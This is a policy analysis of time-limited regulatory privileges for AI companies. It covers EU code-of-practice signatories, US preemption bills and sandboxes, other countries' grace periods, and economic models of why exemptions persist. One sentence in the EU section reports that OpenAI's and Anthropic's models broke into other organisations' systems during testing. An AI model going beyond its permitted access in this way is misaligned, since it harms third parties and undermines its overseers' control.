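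The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, explained how it chose them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. It did not ask others because it had already been in very close contact with them. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

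OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known signatories, received information requests from the AI Office even though they had signed the code. In July 2026, both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report of 14 October, the AI Office sent the requests after it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was asking both for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

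None of this shows that signatories have been treated differently since August. Virkkunen said she chose recipients because of missing documents and unanswered questions, and she did not mention signatures. Signing may still have helped indirectly, because the AI Office had offered close cooperation to signatories in particular, and some developers avoided a request through close dialogue. Checking this would require knowing how many requests signatories and non-signatories received and how much the AI Office already knew about each company. The Commission could publish the number of requests without naming anyone. The reduction in fines is still untested because the only enforcement reported so far is requests for information.

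### An American reward for moving early

The US Clean Air Act is a useful comparison because its reward for early movers had an entry deadline and an end date. In 1990 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write emission standards for toxic air pollutants, one industry at a time. Under section 112(i)(5), an existing plant that cut its toxic emissions by at least 90% (95% for particulates) before the EPA first proposed its industry's standard got six extra years to meet it. A plant could also qualify if it made an enforceable commitment before the proposal and achieved the cut before 1 January 1994.

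Suppose a plant emitted 100 tonnes in 1987 and cut this to 10 tonnes in time to qualify for the extension. The EPA then set a standard that would allow the plant 4 tonnes. The rest of the industry had to comply by 1997, but this plant had until 2003, and its permit held it to 10 tonnes until then. The extension therefore saved it the cost of removing the last 6 tonnes for six years. The plant also took a risk by investing before it knew how strict the standard would be.

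To prevent abuse, Congress required the plant to measure its cut against actual emissions in a base year, normally 1987 or later, and barred it from using a year in which emissions were artificially high. The EPA had to limit how far a plant could make up for very dangerous pollutants, such as dioxins, by cutting less harmful ones. The extension did not cover stricter standards that the EPA might set later if the remaining health risk was too high.

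The EPA's extension shared one weakness with the AI Act's cut-off for high-risk systems. Its six years ran from the date the rest of the industry had to comply, so if the EPA issued a standard late, the extension also ended later. Otherwise it was much stricter than the EU code. The EPA rewarded a measured result, whereas companies qualify for the code's benefits by signing, and the AI Office checks afterwards whether they keep their commitments. The EPA also stopped accepting new companies once it had proposed the standard.

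The comparison has limits. Regulators can measure tonnes of benzene, but there is no agreed measure of how well a company manages the risks of an AI model, so a rule that rewarded a "90% cut in systemic risk" would be meaningless. Some parts of the code are easy to check, though, such as whether a company has published its training-data summary or given outside evaluators access to a model.

### Does the benefit need to last?

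One argument for a lasting benefit is that signatories can leave. They have to disclose a lot about their models under the code, and some would presumably withdraw if they got nothing in return. The AI Office would then have to examine each company's own way of complying, which takes more work than checking many companies against one text. A regulator also has reason to ask fewer questions of a company that has already answered most of them. On this view, the lighter load is more a result of disclosure than a reward, and it should last as long as the company keeps the AI Office informed.

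Companies gain limited leverage by threatening to withdraw from the code, because leaving would save them little. They would still have to meet the Act's duties, report their measures and probably compare them with the code. They have other reasons to stay, such as their reputation with customers and the certainty of working from a text the Commission has accepted as adequate.

The main argument against the benefit is that it makes the code voluntary in name only. William Fry raised this doubt in July 2025, and the extra reporting for companies that refuse to sign supports it. But the Commission maintains that the code adds no duties beyond the Act. If that is right, companies that refuse have to do more to prove their compliance but don't have to meet a higher standard. Meta, which refused, evidently thought it could manage the extra work.

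A more serious problem is that the AI Office may trust signatories more than they deserve. The Commission assumes that signatories are open about their measures, yet the AI Office found that what two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had volunteered was not enough. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify it.

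The information argument therefore justifies lighter treatment for companies that keep the AI Office informed, whether or not they have signed, but not for a signature alone. The guidelines allow the AI Office to make this distinction, because they say only that non-signatories "may" receive more requests. Virkkunen's account of the August requests suggests that the AI Office has begun by looking at what companies disclose. If it continues, the missing end date will do little harm, but the case for shrinking the benefit over time will be stronger if signatures come to count for more than disclosure.

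## Which AI rules outside the EU grant temporary exemptions?

Governments outside the EU more often waive rules for individual companies for a fixed term, postpone a whole law, or temporarily hold back fines than exempt AI systems just because they predate the rules, which is rare. Legislatures have usually set end dates for the privileges they create, but those that officials create on their own authority often have none, like the lighter supervision the European Commission offers signatories.

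### The moratorium on state AI laws

The US has no general federal AI law, so most of the rules that AI companies face there come from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. New companies would have had the same protection as existing ones for the rest of that period. States could have enforced their existing laws again in 2035 without passing anything new, unless Congress had extended the ban.

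In the Senate, the Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to halve the moratorium to five years, with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn soon withdrew her support because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Shortening it had not won enough support, partly because the dispute was also about which laws it would block.

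Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to preempt state enforcement, meaning to override it with federal law. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it ordered the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order relies on lawsuits and financial pressure, so it is much weaker than the moratorium would have been.

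However, the order has no end date. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes the GUARDRAILS Act, a March 2026 bill that would void the order, and notes that overriding a presidential veto would take two thirds of both houses. Opponents may therefore need a two-thirds majority to remove the order, unless a court blocks it or a later president revokes it, whereas AI companies would have needed a majority in Congress to keep their protection under the moratorium after 2035.

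In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the statement, federal law would override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this. Such policy statements normally last until the agency withdraws them.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that again proposed a time limit. ArcaMax reports that the draft would have overridden only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, with a sunset after three years. Laws about how employers or banks use AI would presumably have survived. The draft would also have extended to 2035 a 2015 law that protects companies from antitrust liability when they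 share information about cyber threats.

Part of the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would stand. This would leave little of the privilege, because companies would get no relief in the strictest states. But deciding which state laws count as more protective could take years of litigation.

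All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House.

### The SANDBOX Act's ten-year waiver

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which Senator Cruz proposed in September, would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of particular federal rules while it tests or sells an AI product. The waivers could cover agency rules and guidance, including rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, but not statutes.

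If the office opened the programme in January 2028, a driverless-lorry company could obtain a two-year waiver from the warning-triangle rule that March. It could keep the waiver until March 2038 if it obtained all four two-year renewals. The programme would close in January 2040, twelve years after it opened. A rival that joined in January 2037 would therefore probably get three years instead of ten, though it is unclear from the bill whether a waiver can continue after the programme closes.

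The maximum is firm, but the two-year terms are weak limits because the office's director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the breach. The company would have to explain why the benefits outweigh the risks only in its first application. Its closing report on risks and incidents would be due 30 days before the term ends, which is also the deadline for requesting the first renewal, so the director might have only a month to read the evidence.

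The bill also makes it easy to get a waiver. The agency responsible for a rule has 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension, and if it misses the deadline, the director may presume it has no objection. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who can overrule it. The director may also request waivers, which other companies could then apply to use. Lawfare points out that if an agency refused a waiver the White House office had requested, the office could appeal and then decide the appeal itself.

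The bill includes some safeguards. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages, and companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. The director could revoke a waiver if a company broke its agreement and did not fix the breach within 30 days. The bill also treats the grant of a renewal as a final agency action, which would make it easier to challenge in court. Companies would have to tell customers that the product was a "temporary demonstration", even though it might be on sale for ten years.

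A waiver could also end because Congress repeals the rule. Every year the director would send Congress a message recommending rules for amendment or repeal because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could vote on the list under a fast procedure with two hours of debate. Repealing a rule would end the waiver holders' advantage, because nobody would have to follow it. Changing rules is partly the point of a sandbox. But the message would have to explain why each waived rule, and each rule for which an agency had refused a waiver, should be amended or repealed, and the bill does not ask for a list of rules that proved necessary. The same director would grant the waivers, judge the results and argue for changing the rules.

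The bill has not moved since September 2025, when the Senate referred it to the commerce committee, according to Legilist's *SANDBOX Act* (2025).

### Smaller waivers in Utah, Texas and federal agencies

Utah and Texas already have similar programmes, with shorter limits than the SANDBOX Act. Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company, which may, for example, reduce fines or give the company time to correct a breach while it tests a product. An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the company may ask for one twelve-month extension.

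The Utah act also had its own repeal date, 1 May 2025, but before then the legislature moved it to 1 July 2027. The office cannot extend a company's privilege past the act's limit, but the legislature could extend the programme itself. This extension is weak evidence of entrenchment, since the programme was barely a year old and there was little experience on which to judge it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some state licences or permits. The state's Department of Information Resources runs this sandbox and may extend a test if it finds good cause. The act does not limit the number of extensions, so a test can continue beyond 36 months for as long as the department finds good cause. The act's core bans, such as the one on AI meant to encourage self-harm, still apply during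 testing.

US federal agencies can also exempt their own AI from some safeguards. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, issued memo M-25-21. It requires minimum practices, such as testing before use and human oversight, for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB and can revoke it at any time, but the memo doesn't limit how long a waiver can last.

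### Colorado's late start and its right to cure

Companies in Colorado have benefited mainly from delay. The state passed one of the first broad AI laws in the US in May 2024. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the law was due to start in February 2026, the state postponed it to 30 June, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law starts on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 act "never implemented" and the replacement narrower. EPIC complains that many safety and testing requirements have gone. The postponements therefore gave companies much more than eleven extra months, because they kept the old law from applying until legislators had replaced it. Besides lobbying, the state faced lawsuits over the 2024 act from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department.

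Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no grandfather clause for older systems. It applies to important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, made on or after 1 January 2027, whenever the company bought the software. A hiring system first sold in 2019 is therefore covered from the first applicant it ranks in 2027, whereas in the EU one first sold in November 2027 can escape the high-risk duties for years. Colorado can cover older systems partly because its duties are lighter. They are mostly notices, explanations and a chance of human review, which a company can add without redesigning the product. Developers must also keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years, and similar records would make the EU's exemption for legacy systems easier to police.

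The law contains one privilege with a sunset clause, a "right to cure" that is open to every company. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, the company gets a notice and 60 days to do so before the state can sue. The attorney general may skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The right ends on 1 January 2030, when the subsection that contains it repeals itself.

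The design is good in two respects. The right ends by default, so companies that want to keep it will have to persuade the legislature to pass a bill. Legislators will also have evidence, because each January from 2028 the attorney general must report how many cure periods the state offered and how many companies failed to use them. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection, so it expires on the same day. There will be only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029, and neither will show whether companies behave differently after the right ends.

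The same law also has exemptions with no end date. It largely exempts healthcare providers and health insurers covered by federal privacy law, except in employment decisions, and it treats insurers subject to the state's own rules on algorithms as complying in their insurance business. These exemptions exist mostly because other regulation already applies, so there is less reason for them to expire than for a right to cure.

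Companies are still asking for more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks that duties under the attorney general's rules begin no earlier than twelve months after the final version comes out. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing to plan around. The objection is fair, and people who want the law enforced could also object that the promise has no end date. A twelve-month grace period would delay the duties longer, but its end date would be known.

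A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. LawFuel reports that a court stay in the xAI case covers the new law as well as the old one. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI has 28 days to make once the attorney general's rules are final. If the rules become final on 1 January 2027, xAI can wait until 29 January, and the court may then take months to rule. The law's duties would still begin on a fixed date.

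### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which Clifford Chance's *Artificial Intelligence in 2026* (2026) lists among Asia's new binding laws, took effect in January 2026. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt. The largest fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000, so the relief is worth little to a large company. This grace period is not in the act and has no fixed end. The duties apply from the start and only the penalties are delayed, as with the European Commission's first-year promise to signatories. Unlike the Commission's promise, the Korean one covers all companies, and its end is less clear.

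Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, has a transition period for systems already in operation. Most have twelve months to comply, until 1 March 2027, but those in health, education and finance have eighteen, until 1 September 2027. A faulty system can do serious harm in these sectors, but they get more time, perhaps because a hospital or bank cannot easily replace its system or switch it off. The EU faced the same problem with existing hiring and credit systems, but exempted them until someone redesigns them instead of setting a fixed deadline.

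### Chip plants in China

A US exemption from export controls on chipmaking equipment began as temporary, became indefinite and later became temporary again. In October 2022 the US began to require licences for sending advanced chipmaking equipment to China, partly to slow Chinese progress in AI. The US Commerce Department let Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory chip makers with large plants in China, keep receiving equipment without individual licences for one year. In October 2023 it made the exemption indefinite by naming their plants as "validated end users". Taiwan's TSMC later received the same status for its plant in Nanjing.

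At the end of August 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw this status from the Korean companies' plants on 31 December, and it soon did the same for TSMC. It then replaced the exemption with annual approvals for 2026, accepting the companies' argument that their plants could not run without a steady supply of parts and tools. The privilege now ends each year unless the department renews it, whereas before 2026 it continued unless the department withdrew it.

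The department also said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. This works like a phase-down without a schedule. A plant that cannot upgrade keeps its full exemption, but the exemption loses value as competitors elsewhere move to newer technology.

Commerce could do all this without a vote in Congress, so the indefinite exemption was easier to end than a permanent exemption in a statute. It could also make the new approvals indefinite just as quickly, as it did with the one-year exemption in 2023.

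### Which schemes end by default?

The table includes the proposals that have failed or stalled, because their time limits are likely to return in later bills.

| Scheme | If nobody acts | Renewals | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws (rejected in 2025) | Would have ended after ten years | No set limit | Congress |
| Executive Order 14365 | Continues | Not needed | The president; Congress can override |
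| Three-year preemption (House draft, June 2026) | Would end after three years | No set limit | Congress |
| SANDBOX Act waivers (bill) | Would end after two years | Four, of two years each | White House science office |
| Federal agencies' waivers under M-25-21 | Continue | Not needed | The agency's chief AI officer |
| Utah mitigation agreements | End after twelve months at most | One, of up to twelve months | Utah's AI office |
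| Utah AI Policy Act | Ends on 1 July 2027 | Already extended once | State legislature |
| Texas sandbox | Ends after 36 months at most | For good cause, no set limit | Department of Information Resources |
| Colorado right to cure | Ends on 1 January 2030 | No set limit | State legislature |
| South Korea's grace period on fines | Continues until the government starts to fine | No maximum length | The government |
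| Vietnam's transition for older systems | Ends in March or September 2027 | Only by changing the law | National Assembly |
| Chip plants in China | Ends each year | Yearly, no set limit | US Commerce Department |

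## Why do temporary privileges outlast their end dates?

When an end date arrives, whoever decides on renewal often finds it easier to extend the privilege than to end it, and holders who expect an extension have less reason to prepare. For example, the US exemption for chip plants in China became indefinite after only a year. Economists developed most of the explanations by studying tariffs and subsidies, because governments have long promised temporary help to industries that need time to modernise. An exemption that gives a company time to comply with a new law raises a similar problem.

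### Few winners and many losers

The best-known explanation is that a few privilege holders have more reason to lobby than a scattered public does. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) cites the economist Mancur Olson for it. Suppose ten companies each gain €2 million a year from an exemption that costs 20 million job applicants €2 each. The applicants lose €40 million, twice what the companies gain. But for each company it is worth hiring a lobbyist, while hardly any applicant would give up an afternoon to save €2.

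Companies also have trouble organising, since each would like the others to pay for the lobbying. Suppose an extension is worth 4 to each of three companies, and they must spend 6 between them to get it. If each spends 2, they all gain. But if nobody spends anything, no company will lobby alone, because it would spend 6 to gain 4. Coate and Morris show that both outcomes are stable. If Olson is right, privileges with many small holders should lapse more often than those with a few large holders.

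However, as Coate and Morris point out, this does not explain why a temporary privilege persists. If the ten companies are strong enough to keep the exemption, they were presumably strong enough to get it without first having a temporary version. Something that happens while the privilege is in force must make it easier to defend than it was to obtain.

### Companies build around the privilege

Coate and Morris argue that policies persist because companies invest to suit them and then value them more. In their model, a company can switch between two lines of business at a cost, and the policy favours one of them. The policy-maker cares about both total wealth (the company's profits plus the public's gains and losses) and political contributions.

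Suppose a company earns 10 a year from a product that complies with a rule. If it designs the product around an exemption, it earns 14 with the exemption and 6 without it. Switching designs costs 2. The exemption costs the public 9 a year if the company uses it. The policy-maker will give up one unit of total wealth for one unit of contributions.

If the product complies today, the company earns 10. With an exemption it would earn 14 but spend 2 on switching, so the exemption is worth only 2 to it. Total wealth would fall from 10 to 3, so the policy-maker would want a contribution of 7, which the company will not pay. If the company has already had a year's exemption and designed its product around it, it would earn 14 by keeping the exemption and 8 by switching back, so keeping it is worth 6. Total wealth would be 5 with the exemption and 8 without it, so a contribution of 3 is enough. The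 company pays, and the exemption continues.

The policy-maker and the company's lobbying skills are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the cost of switching. If switching were free, the exemption would lapse, because it would be worth 4 to the company and would reduce total wealth by 5, whatever happened the year before. If Coate and Morris are right, privileges should last longest where holders have spent the most on things that are useful only while the privilege lasts.

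The same reasoning implies that even a short lapse can end a privilege permanently. A company that has gone a year without the exemption has redesigned its product and would pay only 2 to get the exemption back. Coate and Morris use this to explain how a temporary loan condition from a lender such as the World Bank might permanently change a country's policy. They add that a policy-maker who expects a temporary exemption to become permanent may refuse it even if it would benefit everyone in the short run.

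The model makes the strong assumptions that only the company lobbies and that voters cannot replace the policy-maker with a stricter one. Coate and Morris accept that if citizens organised too, policies that reduce total wealth would not pass. In AI law, competitors that have already paid to comply might provide some of this opposition.

Coate and Morris also mention that, while a privilege is in force, its holders may come to see it as an entitlement and fight harder to keep it than they fought to get it. They may also discover who the other holders are, which makes it easier to organise. The AI Office's taskforce for signatories of the EU code of practice could help signatories get to know one another and organise.

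### The buyer who never gained

A privilege can also become harder to end because it changes hands. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) explained why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off. He argued that those already in the industry when a programme began gained from it, and the price of entering the industry then rose to match the benefit.

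Suppose an exemption saves a software company €1 million a year, and investors expect a return of 10%. A buyer will pay about €10 million extra for the company because of the exemption, and the seller keeps that gain. The buyer then earns only the normal 10% return on the €10 million, but loses all of it if the exemption ends. *The transitional gains trap* (Carden and Moore, 2025) uses this argument, which comes from Tullock, to explain why holders fight to keep privileges that earn them only the ordinary competitive return.

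A credible end date largely solves this problem. If the buyer is sure that the exemption has five years left, it is worth about €3.8 million, and the yearly savings will repay that price with interest by the end date. But a buyer who expects endless renewals will still pay €10 million and will lose money if the date holds, and the prospect of that loss becomes an argument for extending the exemption.

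The trap also requires an asset that people can buy. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) describes the benefit as built into the price of an asset that people must own to receive it. Under the AI Act, a buyer of a company with an exempt hiring system would presumably keep the exemption, so the company's price can include the exemption's value. A signature on the code of practice is hard to sell separately, and any company can sign for free, so it should add little to a company's price.

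### A promise that nobody believes

Even a government that ignores lobbyists may fail to end a privilege. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. Staiger and Tabellini's *Discretionary Trade Policy and Excessive Protection* (1987) showed that a benevolent government's plans can be time-inconsistent when it wants to help people who lose from trade.

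Suppose imports become cheaper, and workers in the affected industry must decide whether to move to another one. If the government could bind itself not to impose a tariff, many would move. But Amin (2003) explains in *Time Inconsistency of Trade Policy and Multilateralism* that the usual harm of a tariff, its distortion of what people produce, disappears once production is fixed. After workers have decided to stay, a tariff therefore looks like a way to help them with little harm. Workers foresee this, so too many of them stay, and the government gives more protection than it would have chosen in advance. The same could happen when companies decide whether to prepare for a new AI rule.

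There is some evidence that the ability to reconsider affects what governments do. *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1991) compared two kinds of US tariff decision. Under the "escape clause" of the Trade Act of 1974, the government could judge each industry's request for protection separately. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks, it chose which products to exempt from a general tariff cut and had less room to change its mind afterwards. The paper found that the degree of discretion measurably affected the decisions. The evidence comes from one country, and the two settings may have differed in other ways.

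Tornell's 1989 article *Inconsistencia dinámica de los programas proteccionistas* moved the problem from workers to the protected industry. In Tornell's model, the government wants free trade but must keep employment in the industry above a politically negotiated level. It protects the industry while the industry invests to cut its costs. If costs are still too high at the end date, ending protection would push employment below that level, so the government renews it. The industry invests slightly too little to make renewal unnecessary, because renewal is worth more to it than the extra efficiency.

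Tornell then tested a popular remedy, a subsidy that depends on cost-cutting investment, and found that it generally fails. A struggling industry first needs general help, which it can spend on other things, and the subsidy it loses by investing too little is worth less than the renewal it gains. A larger subsidy also fails unless the industry cares very little about the future, because a government that overpays now will probably overpay again. Tornell names two exceptions. An industry that would earn enough on the world market has no reason to hold back on investment. In Japan, the government supported only the strongest companies in each sector, which encouraged fierce competition between them.

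*Incentives, Protection, and Time Consistency* (Wright, 1995) found that when everyone can see the effort and costs of a company protected by a tariff, the company does less to cut costs than it would if the government could commit to removing the tariff. The company tries harder when the government cannot see its costs, but the government then cannot adjust the tariff to them. A regulator who knows exactly how unready a company is may find it harder to refuse an extension.

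Governments can try to bind themselves through an outside agreement, such as a trade treaty. Amin quotes the objection that world trade rules let countries suspend their commitments when an industry is suffering, which is when governments most need to be bound.

### An extension game with numbers

Suppose complying with a new rule by its deadline would cost a company 10. If the company isn't ready, the regulator can order it to withdraw its product. The company would then lose 20, and the public would lose 12 because hospitals or employers depend on the product. Or the regulator can extend the exemption for a year, and the public would lose 5 from harm that the rule would have prevented.

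We can solve a game like this by starting from the last decision. If the company is unready on the date, withdrawing the privilege would cost 12 and extending it for a year would cost 5, so the regulator extends. The company can predict this, and because complying costs it 10 and waiting costs it nothing, it waits. A year later the regulator faces the same choice and extends again, and the company never complies. After three years the public has lost 15, more than withdrawal would have cost, although each extension was the cheaper choice when the regulator made it.

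The result changes if the regulator looks further ahead. Suppose everyone expects the regulator to withdraw unready products in year 4, so the company would comply then. In year 3 an extension costs the public 5, and the regulator grants it. In year 2 an extension leads to another in year 3 and costs 10 in total, which is still less than the 12 that withdrawal would cost. But in year 1 an extension would lead to two more and cost 15, so the regulator would rather withdraw the product. The company expects this and complies in year 1.

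*Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (Matsuyama, 1990) studies an endless game in which a government threatens to open its market to make a company invest. The outcomes in which neither side acts at random all run in cycles, and one of them produces the best possible temporary protection. That outcome is not "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the two sides could later agree on something they both prefer. The example above has the same weakness. If the company is unready in year 1, withdrawal costs the public 12 and the company 20, while one more year followed by compliance would cost them only 5 and 10. Both therefore prefer the extra year, and a company that expects to get it has no reason to be ready.

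Two changes to the numbers make the company comply.

In the first, rivals already comply, so customers can switch to them and the public loses only 3 from withdrawal. The regulator now prefers withdrawal to an extension, and the company complies because 10 is less than 20. This fits Tornell's point about competition in Japan. Companies also have a reason to be late together, since the public's loss from withdrawal stays at 12 while none of them is ready. If one company complies and can serve the others' customers, the others become vulnerable to withdrawal.

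In the second, each extension carries a fee. A fee of 11 for one year makes compliance cheaper than a single extension. A fee of 4 a year is enough if the company expects to need at least three extensions, because the fees would total at least 12 and compliance costs 10. The fee gives the company a reason to comply, but it also gives the regulator less reason to refuse an extension. With a fee of 4, the public loses only 1 from an extension instead of 5, and with any fee above 5 it gains. The regulator must also be unable to waive the fee. Otherwise the company can reach the deadline unready and unable to pay, and the regulator faces the original choice again.

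| | Withdrawal costs the public | A year's extension costs the public | If the company is unready, the regulator | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12 | 5 | Extends | Waits |
| Rivals comply | 3 | 5 | Withdraws the product | Complies |
| Fee of 4 a year | 12 | 1 | Extends | Complies if it expects three or more extensions |
| Fee of 11 a year | 12 | Nothing; it gains 6 | Extends | Complies |

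The game assumes that the company could have complied in time. That was only partly true of the EU's high-risk rules in 2026, because the technical standards were late. An extension in such a case does not prove that companies held back on purpose. But companies still learn from it that the regulator extends deadlines when enough of them are unready, and they may remember this when the standards are finished.

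### What the form of the privilege does to timing

Economists have also studied when a protected company adopts a new technology, which resembles the question of when an exempt company starts to comply. Miyagiwa and Ohno (1995), in *Closing the Technology Gap under Protection*, found that a permanent tariff speeds up adoption, while a permanent quota, which limits the quantity of imports, delays it unless the quota is very tight. Protection that lasts until the company adopts the technology always delays adoption, presumably because adopting then means losing the protection as well as paying for the technology.

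The AI Act's exemption for legacy high-risk systems has the same form, so the result supports the worry that providers will put off redesigns. A fixed end date would remove this effect, because the exemption would end on that date whether or not the provider redesigned the system.

A later article by Miyagiwa and Ohno, *Credibility of Protection and Incentives to Innovate* (1999), examines protection with a fixed end date. If a company expects an extension should it fail to innovate by then, it spends less on research than it would under free trade, and its spending eventually falls to zero as the date approaches. This prediction is useful because it can be checked. Companies that believe in a deadline should speed up their preparations as it gets closer. If they slow down instead, they probably expect more time.

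They also found that a company spends less on research than it would under free trade if it suspects that innovating before the end date will lead the government to remove protection early. A government that shortens a promised exemption for companies that are ready early would therefore discourage them from preparing early. The effects on compliance might be smaller, because complying with a known rule is more predictable than research, which may fail.

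In the model in *Why Industrial Policies Fail* (Karp and Perloff, 1993), a government subsidises a home company's investment to help it gain ground on a foreign rival. The government's influence shrinks in proportion to the length of time for which it can commit to a policy, and may disappear as that time approaches zero. This is because investment depends on future policy as well as current policy, and a government that can change its mind next month controls only current policy. Subsidies on output keep their effect, because a company can decide how much to sell this month without guessing next month's policy. For AI law, this suggests that a series of short extensions is a poor way to get companies to invest in compliance, even when each extension comes with conditions.

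Miravete's *Time-Consistent Protection with Learning by Doing* shows that protection can succeed even if the government cannot bind itself in advance, provided that companies' costs fall as they gain production experience. Such learning seems less likely to help with AI exemptions, because a vendor that sells an exempt hiring system for five years learns a lot about hiring but not necessarily how to document training data or run a conformity assessment.

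### Do end dates help or feed lobbying?

The main argument for sunset clauses, which the legal scholar Jacob Gersen has defended, is that legislators learn more before they vote again. Suppose an exemption brings benefits worth 5 a year, and its yearly cost to the public is equally likely to be 2 or 8. A permanent exemption gains nothing on average. If legislators instead grant it for one year, find out the true cost and renew it only if the cost is 2, then after the first year the exemption gains 3 a year half the time, or 1.5 a year on average. The gain disappears if nobody measures the cost, or if legislators renew the exemption whatever they find.

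However, every renewal is an occasion for lobbying. Companies need one successful campaign to win a permanent exemption, but they need one every five years to keep an exemption with a five-year sunset, and the money they spend produces nothing for anyone else. Politicians may even benefit from the repeated campaigns. In Coate and Morris's model, an incumbent is more willing to introduce a policy the more likely re-election is, because a re-elected incumbent also receives the next contribution. On this view, a sunset clause can make a privilege easier to create without making the privilege easier to end.

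If sunsets work by providing information, renewals should follow evaluations, and some privileges should shrink or end when the evaluations are bad. If sunsets mainly encourage lobbying, renewals should be nearly automatic and depend little on the evidence. Each argument can be true of different privileges, depending on whether anyone other than the holders takes part in the renewal. The reports on Colorado's right to cure, for example, will help opponents only if they read them and go to the hearings.

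### When is a grandfather clause worth having?

A grandfather clause, which spares old products from immediate compliance, can still make economic sense because changing an existing product often costs more than building it correctly from the start. Steven Shavell, an economist who writes about law, has argued along these lines. Suppose compliance prevents 6 in harm to the public over a system's life, and costs a vendor 4 if it is built into a new system but 10 if an old one has to be rebuilt. New systems should then comply and old ones should not, because rebuilding an old system would cost 4 more than the harm it prevents.

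But this argument depends on how long the old system will stay in use. If the harm is 1.5 a year, rebuilding at a cost of 10 is worthwhile for any system that will last seven years or more. Only systems that will soon disappear should therefore keep their exemption. The AI Act does roughly the reverse for private users, because its exemption lasts as long as the design does.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made the best-known case against this kind of relief. Businesses live with changes in prices, fashions and technology without compensation, and Kaplow saw little reason to treat a change in the law differently. Relief also discourages businesses from preparing for new rules. In the example above, a vendor can pay 4 to comply now or risk paying 10 later. If it thinks there is an even chance of a new rule, waiting costs 5 on average, so it builds compliance in from the start. If it expects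 a grandfather clause, waiting costs nothing, so it builds a system that will be expensive to fix.

Kaplow's argument has two reasonable replies, but neither justifies an exemption for products that companies designed after they knew about the rule. The first is that a small company can't insure itself against new laws as easily as a large one, which can spread the risk over many products. The second is that legislators may be unable to pass a law without relief if existing companies would otherwise block it. The European legislature adopted the AI Act in 2024, yet the cut-off for high-risk systems in the listed uses is December 2027. A vendor who designs a hiring system in 2026 can read the requirements before writing any code, so it could have avoided the cost of rebuilding. If the purpose is to spare companies costs they could not foresee, the cut-off should be close to the date when the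 rule became known, even if the duties start years later.

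## Which temporary measures in trade law ended, and which stayed?

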